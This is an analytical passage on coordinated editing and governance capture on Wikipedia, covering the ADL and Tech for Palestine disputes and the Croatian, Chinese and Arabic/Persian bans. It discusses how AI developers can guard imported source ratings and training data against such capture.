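The most detailed rebuttal is Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (November 2026). The ADL accuses Tech for Palestine, an advocacy group, of recruiting people to edit Wikipedia, so the group has an interest in the outcome. It says it traced every claim in the ADL's reports back to the edits and found none to be accurate. That is too sweeping, since the edits described above are easy to find. The group argues more reasonably that a list of removals and changes of emphasis is different from a list of false statements.

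### Messages that showed coordination

The Arbitration Committee has found coordination in this dispute several times, on both sides. In these cases it had evidence that people had contacted one another, whereas the ADL's analysis inferred contact from editing patterns.

In January 2024, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee announced the results of an inquiry into email canvassing (*Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*). It found that since at least October 2023, one or more banned editors had been recruiting people to promote a pro-Israel point of view by joining discussions and making "proxy edits", which are edits on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to make them. The committee used checkuser data and information people had sent in, and wrote that three editors had "most likely" made proxy edits. It banned two of them from Wikipedia and the third from the subject.

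The committee listed 15 discussions that the campaign had targeted, including ones on whether to describe Israel in terms of apartheid and how to cover sexual violence in the article on the war. One was about removing a particular source from an article, but none took place on the noticeboard where editors rate publishers. The finding therefore casts doubt on some articles, but not directly on the reliability labels.

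Three of the 15 were votes on whether to delete the articles "Genocide against Palestinians", "Nakba denial" and "Glorification of martyrdom in Palestinian society". The ADL cites articles with the same three titles as examples of the 30 editors voting as a bloc. Pro-Israel canvassers were bringing in votes on the same subjects, which matters when judging whether the editors' votes are evidence of pro-Palestinian coordination.

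Pro-Palestinian editors were organising as well. The Jerusalem Post reported that in December 2024 the committee banned two editors indefinitely and restricted three more for canvassing outside Wikipedia. On 25 April 2025 it banned two editors from the whole site for misconduct outside Wikipedia. It said it had reviewed a 244-page dossier about a Wikipedia channel on Tech for Palestine's Discord chat server (Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025)).

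Those editors were officially found to have committed misconduct, but the scale of the operation is disputed. Tech for Palestine says the ADL's own data shows only 260 edits over eight months, none of them in the core articles on the conflict. The ADL attributes more than a million edits to the 30 editors it identified. If the 260 figure is right, the confirmed campaign was tiny compared with the alleged one.

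Tech for Palestine also lists 17 pro-Israel efforts to influence Wikipedia since 2001 and says nine are still active. They range from editing courses to secret recruitment of editors by CAMERA, a group that monitors news coverage of Israel. The list offers useful leads. However, Wikipedia allows teaching people to edit but prohibits secretly directing their votes, so the number of efforts is a poor guide to how many broke the rules.

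### What banned editors leave behind

Wikipedia's rules let anyone undo edits made in defiance of a ban. Edits from before the ban stay unless somebody objects to them on their merits, so a ban doesn't by itself repair earlier damage. Keeping those edits by default is sensible for an encyclopedia, because an editor banned for insulting people may have written hundreds of accurate articles.

The ADL asked Wikipedia to start undoing the sanctioned editors' work in January 2025. In October 2026, the ADL complained in *Damage Done* (2026) that this hadn't happened. Wikipedia had banned six of the editors from the topic and three from the site, but according to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), nobody had systematically reviewed their work. In six major articles, including "Hamas" and "Zionism", 91% of one banned editor's work was still in place.

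The 91% survival figure is alleged, though someone could check it from the edit histories. It also needs to be compared with the survival rate of other editors' text in the same articles. If that rate is 90%, then 91% is normal. Text can also survive because editors have reviewed it and think it is right. The figure does support the modest claim that a ban leaves most of a person's work in place.

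The ADL reports that coordinated editing fell by about 95% after its first report, under pressure from Congress and others. The January bans had already removed some of the most active people, so the report may explain only part of the drop. The ADL now accuses 19 accounts, 11 of them newly identified, of continuing with subtler methods. It says the 11 made the latest edit on about 60% of 229 articles. Israel National News describes this as effectively holding the page's current text, but the latest edit may have changed only a comma, and the rest of the page is by other people.

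One of the ADL's examples is a November 2023 edit that removed about 24,400 characters from the article on the Gaza war, including forensic evidence of atrocities on October 7 (The Yeshiva World, *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them*, 2026). A developer who used the edit history to highlight every word that banned editors added would miss this deletion. Finding it requires comparing the article with an older version.

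In the other example, on 10 October 2023, an editor moved most of the material about human shields and abuses by Hamas into a separate article, "Criticism of Hamas". Readers were then opening the main article nearly a million times a day, and they would no longer see that material there. The move matters less for a model that trains on all of Wikipedia, because it still gets both articles, but a chatbot that retrieves only the main article misses the material.

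### How the campaigns came to light

| Case | Grade | How it came to light | Time before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda links | Links proved, planting alleged | Researchers searched for known domains | Up to about three years |
| Orangemoody | Officially found | Editors and checkusers investigated | At least several months |
| Portland | Alleged | People in the industry talked to journalists | Up to ten years |
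| Pro-Israel canvassing | Officially found | Editors reported it to the committee | About three months |
| Tech for Palestine's channel | Misconduct by some editors officially found | A dossier of chats | At least eight months, by the group's own account |
| The ADL's 30 editors | Edits proved, coordination alleged | Statistics on editing patterns | Over ten years |

The canvassing was among the quickest to be discovered, probably because canvassers have to write to people they don't fully control, any of whom can report it. A paid editor working alone on a client's page sends no messages that someone could leak. The known cases therefore probably overstate how common recruitment is relative to quiet, patient editing.

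A developer who copies Wikipedia also copies every slanted change that editors haven't undone. Carlini and colleagues proposed randomising the snapshot order or holding back recent edits. These measures would help against vandalism just before a snapshot, but not against a change that has been in an article for six years.

To deal with those changes, a developer needs the edit history as well as the text. The developer could list the accounts that Wikipedia has blocked for undisclosed paid editing, sockpuppetry or off-site coordination, find the articles those accounts changed most, and compare each article with the version from before they edited it. A person could then review the differences in the most important articles, and the developer could give the rest a lower weight in training. Automatically reversing all the accounts' edits would be a mistake, because it would discard good work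 and let a faction remove its opponents' writing from AI systems by getting them banned.

The developer would also have to download Wikipedia again before each training run and record the date, because an old copy lacks any paragraphs that editors have restored since.

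## How a curating community is captured

A fresh download helps only if honest editors are free to restore what others removed. Between about 2011 and 2020, editors on Croatian Wikipedia often weren't, because the people slanting the articles also ran the site. This is governance capture, in which a faction takes over a community's offices and rules and uses them for its own ends. It is harder for a developer to guard against than paid editing or canvassing, because the faction includes the people who would normally block offenders.

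### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

Volunteers launched Croatian Wikipedia in February 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second group of administrators took over. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024), Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed editors about what this group did.

One editor said the group's leader wanted to "rule Wikipedia". For a time the leader was practically the only active bureaucrat (an editor who can appoint and remove administrators), and people could gain powers only through personal ties to the core group. A second prominent administrator set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where members agreed on a position before presenting it on the site as the common view. Members also used sockpuppets to rig the election of administrators.

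According to a steward (an elected volunteer with powers across all editions), the second administrator installed two friendly checkusers, one of whom later fabricated technical data as part of a defence. These posts were especially useful to control because outsiders have to take a checkuser's findings on trust.

The group could then punish anyone who objected. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, and cited a policy against hate speech. Another editor told Kharazian and colleagues that administrators watched for edits on LGBT subjects and kept deleting them over technicalities of language or style. Many people stopped editing.

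The Wikimedia Foundation later published an assessment of the case, which said the group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies" (quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*). If that is right, a group of friends and political allies was enough to take over an encyclopedia that people read on about 4 million devices a month.

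### The Jasenovac article

Their best-known use of this power was in the article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration camp. The Ustasha, a fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state, ran the camp. Its regime massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. Wikipedia's English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a "concentration and extermination camp", but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp".

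The article did cite sources. It gave historians' estimates of the number of victims, but gave equal weight to much lower estimates from people known for denying the crimes. The Serbian news site Telegraf reported in *The shame of Croatian Wikipedia* that the article listed as a relevant source a book by Igor Vukić that calls Jasenovac a work camp. Its first footnote was an interview with Vukić. An automatic check for missing citations would have found little wrong with the article, and a check for rejected sources would have worked only if someone outside the group had rated the sources.

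### How volunteers and outsiders undid it

Editors began complaining about Croatian Wikipedia around 2007, and the press was reporting on it by 2010 (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*). Because the administrators controlled local discussions, dissenters took their complaints to Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all editions discuss common problems. They opened several requests for comment, but these changed little for years. In 2018 the news site Balkan Insight described how the edition played down the Ustasha's crimes, and cited Croatian historians who considered it unreliable.

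In November 2020, volunteers in another request for comment banned an administrator with the username Kubura from all Wikimedia sites. By then, the community had removed many of the other administrators. Smallbones describes Kubura as the group's leader, and one participant in the discussion said Kubura had an "army of socks" (extra accounts run by the same person). The Record credits the Foundation with the ban, but volunteers were mostly responsible for it.

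The Foundation published its assessment in June 2021. It didn't name the author, an outside expert, apparently to prevent harassment. A Foundation official described the expert as a native speaker with decades of experience analysing organised disinformation. The assessment found "systemic, deeply-rooted bias and disinformation" and called the case "project capture". Readers can't judge an anonymous author's record, and the Foundation was reviewing a problem it had largely left to volunteers for a decade. But anyone who reads Croatian can check the article versions in the edit history.

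The expert partly blamed the decision to have separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions, although speakers of all three can understand one another. The separation let editors sort themselves by political outlook, so each edition lost people who would have objected. The assessment recommended rebuilding the Croatian edition's rules with outside help, choosing administrators jointly with the neighboring editions, and considering a merger. It also warned that the banned administrators could return under new names and recapture the site.

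Wikipedia's rules for global bans make a repeat harder to stop. Maggie Dennis, a Wikimedia Foundation vice-president, explained that volunteers can ban someone from all sites only if several independent communities have banned that person. She raised the problem after a group tried to use French Wikipedia to influence a national election. French editors blocked its members in February 2022, after eight months, but the Foundation had to issue the global bans. Unlike French Wikipedia, an edition controlled by a faction won't ban the faction's members, and editors elsewhere have little reason to ban people who never edit their site.

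### Why Serbian Wikipedia escaped

The split into national editions can't fully explain the capture, because Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedia came from the same split and nobody took them over in this way. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared the Croatian edition with its neighbors, mainly the Serbian one.

| | Croatian | Serbian | Bosnian | Serbo-Croatian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 213,000 | 662,000 | 90,000 | 457,000 |
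| Active editors (monthly average since 2016) | 181 | 318 | 44 | 40 |
| Readers' devices (monthly average since 2016) | 4 million | 4 million | 1 million | 2 million |

The researchers interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022. Five worked mainly on Croatian Wikipedia, four on the Serbian edition, one on the English edition and five across many editions. The interviews averaged 67 minutes, excluding one conducted by email. The researchers labelled each passage of the transcripts by subject, grouped the labels into themes and used these to build an explanation. They propose that three features together made the Croatian edition vulnerable.

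The first is an edition's value as a target. Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia each had many readers and a community receptive to national stories. Nationalists had little to gain by controlling the Serbo-Croatian edition, which had plenty of articles but was "invisible" to most Croatian internet users, according to one editor. That editor said it served "refugees" tired of nationalist disputes, and another called it a place for "outcasts".

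The Croatian edition also gave few people positions of authority in its early years. By contrast, a founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. The Serbian edition's leadership was politically mixed as a result, and one editor estimated that it was about half liberal and half right-wing. This meant that neither side could easily take over, and there were more people to deal with abuse.

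The remaining feature is personal and informal rule. In June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page about administrators still had no procedure for removing one, and the edition had no written policy on blocking. Serbian Wikipedia had both. It also required voters in administrator elections to have an account at least three months old and a minimum number of recent edits, which makes it harder to vote with newly created sockpuppets. A local nonprofit, Wikimedia Serbia, brought the edition more outside attention.

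In the researchers' model, a valuable edition is at highest risk of capture if its offices are closed and its rule is personal, and at lowest risk if its offices are open and its rules are formal. An edition with only one of these strengths is at medium risk. Open offices are not enough on their own, because an organised group could easily join and take over an edition that gave powers to everyone who stayed a month but had no way to remove those powers.

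The explanation is plausible, but comparing two editions can't test it. The Croatian edition was both more closed and less formal than the Serbian one, so the outcome doesn't show which difference mattered. The Serbian edition also had more editors, partly because more people speak Serbian (about 7.3 million, compared with 4.9 million for Croatian). Its size alone may have protected it.

The capture could also have caused the lack of rules. The evidence that there was no procedure for removing administrators dates from 2021, after a decade of capture, and the captors had an incentive not to write rules that would limit them. Evidence about the early years is better for determining which came first, but it depends on people's memories of events more than 15 years earlier.

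Some perspectives are missing too. Two former Croatian administrators who reportedly played key roles didn't respond to the researchers, and most of the interviewees cared a lot about disinformation. None of the researchers spoke the two sites' languages fluently, so they interviewed people in English and used machine translation to check the themes against discussions on the sites.

Editors have reported similar trouble on Azerbaijani Wikipedia, including abusive blocks, sockpuppets, decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide. There have been comparable complaints about the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. A stronger test would score many editions on how open and formal they were in their first few years, then check which ones later had serious governance complaints.

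Until someone does this, a developer can still use the features as a quick check before importing an edition's ratings. The developer would look up how many people can appoint administrators, whether a procedure exists for removing one, and whether anyone has ever used it successfully.

### The 2021 bans on Chinese Wikipedia

On 13 September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven Chinese Wikipedia users and removed administrator powers from 12 others. This followed a year-long investigation centred on Wikimedians of Mainland China, a group the Foundation didn't recognise, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2021). The group had almost 300 members.

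The Foundation said it was worried about "community capture". Its concerns included off-site canvassing in administrator elections and possible extortion of editors with advanced powers. In Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021), Dennis refers to "infiltration" of elected bodies and of positions with access to personal data. The Next Web's *Why Wikimedia banned seven Chinese based editors for ‘infiltration’* (2021) quotes a statement that some editors promoted "the aims of China, as interpreted through whatever filters they may bring to bear". The quoted words contain no accusation that an official directed those editors.

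Other allegations were more specific. Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021) describes screenshots of a chat in which mainland editors discussed reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police. The two sides had been fighting over articles on the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The screenshots are evidence of a threat, but they don't show that anyone carried it out. Later reporting, which Kharazian and colleagues cite, alleged harassment that in one case escalated to physical assault.

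An editor quoted in TeeVeeed and colleagues says that after the bans, an overwhelming majority on Chinese Wikipedia voted to remove links to the group's websites. The editor calls this proof that the group had hijacked the community. The vote is weak evidence of that, because the Foundation had just banned some of the people who might have voted the other way.

In The Signpost's *I've been desysopped* (2021), one of the removed administrators denies ever editing disputed articles and says the Foundation refused to explain its decision or accept an appeal. The Foundation had removed a third of the edition's active administrators, including four of the ten busiest. New editors in mainland China, who need an administrator's help to get around Wikipedia's block on proxy connections, were left waiting for weeks. The administrator also argues that almost nobody sympathetic to Beijing, or even comfortable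 with it, now holds office, which upsets the balance between editors from the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

The Foundation released no detailed evidence, so nobody outside it can fully check either account. The administrator's last point matters to developers even if every ban was justified, because a purge, like a takeover, changes who settles disputes about sources. Ratings made shortly after a purge therefore also need another look.

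### The 2022 bans in the Middle East and North Africa

On 6 December 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation banned 16 users from all its sites. It said it had confirmed that some had "close connections with external parties" and had coordinated their edits to advance those parties' aims. It didn't name the parties. Ten of the banned users were from Arabic Wikipedia and six from the Persian edition, according to *Coverage of 2022 bans reveals editors serving long sentences in Saudi Arabia* (Kolbe and JPxG, 2023). Seven of the ten were administrators, out of only 26 for 1.2 million articles, and two were checkusers, who can see the IP addresses of registered editors.

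A month later two human rights groups, DAWN and SMEX, alleged that the Saudi government had recruited the administrators as its agents. Their statement, DAWN's *Saudi Arabia* (2023), cites unnamed sources close to Wikipedia and to two imprisoned editors, Osama Khalid and Ziyad al-Sofiani. Saudi courts had sentenced Khalid to 32 years and al-Sofiani to eight. The groups say the two went to prison for adding information about the persecution of activists.

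The Foundation denied finding that the Saudi government had "infiltrated" Wikipedia, and said the bans had nothing to do with the arrests. The groups had made mistakes, such as describing all 16 users as Saudi administrators. In an update, they said at least nine of the 16 were in Saudi Arabia, and gave examples of edits by banned administrators. One set softened the description of the government's detention of Jamal Khashoggi, DAWN's founder and a journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018. These edits are consistent with government direction, but a patriotic volunteer could also have made them.

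Kolbe and JPxG point out that, despite its denial, the Foundation has never said who the external parties were if not the Saudi government. It may have good reason to keep quiet, since editors can go to prison. But without that information, a developer can treat the coordination as an official finding and the Saudi government's role only as an allegation.

Arabic Wikipedia's editors voted 38 to 2 for a statement condemning the Foundation's secret investigation. They said they had lost 30% of their administrators at once, including two who ran maintenance bots. We can't tell from the vote count whether the community was defending its independence or the banned users still had many friends there.

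Threats can also capture an honest community. In August 2021 the Foundation restricted who may hold roles with access to private data, such as checkuser. It now refuses these roles to people who live in places that have blocked its sites if others know where they live, though it can make exceptions. Kolbe and JPxG consider this weak protection, because a government may discover a checkuser's address later and force them to hand over data on other editors.

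### What captured ratings do to a search

The Croatian group is known for rewriting articles, not for publishing a list of rated sources. But suppose a similar group controlled such a list, and a developer used it to set source weights. A user asks about Jasenovac, and the search returns a fringe page with a similarity of 0.70 to the question and a scholarly page with a similarity of 0.75. The system multiplies each page's similarity by its publisher's weight.

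| Weights used | Fringe page | Scholarly page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Honest (0.30 fringe, 0.95 scholarly) | 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 | 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71 |
| Captured (0.90 fringe, 0.40 scholarly) | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 |

Weights based on honest ratings turn the scholarly page's narrow lead over the fringe page into a large one, but if a group has captured the ratings, the weights put the fringe page well ahead. The developer would then have done better with no weights. Weights need to differ widely to have much effect, but a wider range also lets a group that captures the ratings do more damage.

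A developer can correct the source weights in a retrieval system as soon as someone discovers the problem, but might have to retrain the model if those weights also shaped its training corpus.

Permanence, the share of the time since a site's first citation that editors have kept citing it, fails as a substitute for the list for the same reason. If captors protect a revisionist site for 950 of the 1,000 days since someone first cited it, its permanence is 0.95. If they delete a historian's site after 20 days and block whoever restores it, that site's permanence over the same period is 0.02.

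Other clues from editors' behavior would also mislead a program. D'Ignazi and colleagues' program counts final removals by registered editors against a site. Captors are registered editors, so their removals would count against the historian. Measuring permanence in revisions instead of days wouldn't help, because every edit that leaves the revisionist site in place would count in its favor.

### How AI developers raise the prize

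People try to capture a community when they expect to gain more than it costs them. If $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is the value of control and $C$ is the cost of the attempt, it is worth trying when

$$pV > C$$

Importing a community's ratings raises $V$. At present, someone who controls source discussions on a small edition influences that edition's readers. If a popular chatbot adopted the ratings, the same person would influence its users too, including people who never open Wikipedia. The extra use wouldn't raise $C$, because it brings no new volunteers to defend the site.

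Using Wikipedia's ratings for AI data would increase the incentive for capture most in small editions. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions have only about 40 active editors each, and Kharazian and colleagues think they escaped capture partly because they weren't worth capturing. If a developer relied on such an edition to rate local publishers, it would become worth capturing. English Wikipedia is already a valuable target, but it has far more editors, and the steward in the study thought a private clique would find it hard to subvert its established power structures. Critics also accuse English Wikipedia of bias, but that is a different problem, since a community can lean one way without anyone having seized it.

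A developer could lower $V$ by limiting how much any one community's verdict can change a page's weight. This would be better than keeping its use of the ratings secret to avoid attracting captors, because secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the developer's decisions.

### Testing the safeguards

Nobody appears to have tested safeguards for imported ratings in practice, but the known cases of capture give some idea of which would have helped.

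**Several independent raters.** Suppose three raters score the fringe publisher and one of them is captured, so that the weights are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.30. The median, or middle value, is still 0.30. A captor would need to control two of the three raters to change it. If each has a probability $c$ of being captured, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are captured is

$$3c^2(1-c) + c^3$$

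For $c$ = 5%, this is about 0.7%. The real risk would be higher because raters read one another's work and may share the same prejudices. The main drawback is limited coverage. Media Bias/Fact Check rated fewer than a quarter of the domains on Wikipedia's list, and raters that specialise in news sites may not have rated a Croatian history book. A developer would also have to pay for some of the ratings.

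Comparing articles across language editions would have flagged the Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac, which did not call it an extermination camp, while four large editions did. It would also raise false alarms. One study of articles on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre found that the Dutch edition referred to the "fall" of the town, the English to a "massacre" and the Bosnian to genocide. Such differences can arise without a takeover, so a person who knows the subject would have to review each alarm. Automatically siding with the majority would take less work, but it would let large editions overrule small ones on local matters that the small editions' editors may understand better. Comparing source ratings directly is harder still, since few editions have a list of them.

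A developer could wait 90 days before using a changed rating, which would give editors time to reverse a decision swung by a sudden influx of canvassers. The Arbitration Committee took about three months to expose the pro-Israel email campaign, so 90 days might be just long enough for something similar. The delay would not have helped against the Croatian group, which stayed in control for nearly a decade. Waiting also leaves a new propaganda site unpenalised when it may be doing the most harm. A sensible compromise is to act quickly on negative ratings of previously unrated sites and delay changes to long-established ratings.

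When a community logs the reasons for its ratings, an outsider can compare each verdict with the evidence. A developer could find out this way that a historian's site had lost its good rating for a trivial fault. But people who have captured a community can write reasons too. The Croatian administrators cited rules on hate speech and style, but made their real decisions in private chats. A log is therefore useful only if someone who reads the language follows the links and checks whether the publisher did what its accusers say, which takes an expert's time. Logged reasons can also endanger people in a country like Saudi Arabia if they identify who supplied the evidence.

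**Appeals.** An appeal to the people who made the decision would have achieved nothing in Croatia, and the appeals to Meta-Wiki took years. The developer would need to send appeals to people outside the community, perhaps a paid panel with editors from several other editions. The reviewers should hear from blocked editors as well as publishers, because the editors are more likely to know what happened. However, propagandists can appeal too. A state broadcaster can file a complaint every month, and a volunteer may not have time to answer each one. Requiring new evidence for a second appeal, as Wikipedia's rules do for reopening ratings, would limit repeat complaints.

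If ratings expired after two years, a captured one would stop doing damage unless someone renewed it. The captors would renew it, so renewal has to involve people from outside the community. On a list of 1,156 domains, that would mean about 11 decisions a week, many of them about publishers that haven't changed. The developer also has to decide what happens when nobody renews a rating in time. Giving the two Jasenovac pages a neutral weight of 0.50 would produce scores of 0.35 and about 0.38, putting the scholarly page narrowly ahead again. But the same rule would raise the weight of a propaganda site whose bad rating had lapsed only because volunteers were busy. For sites with a proven record of fabrication, it would be safer to keep the old rating until someone reviews it.
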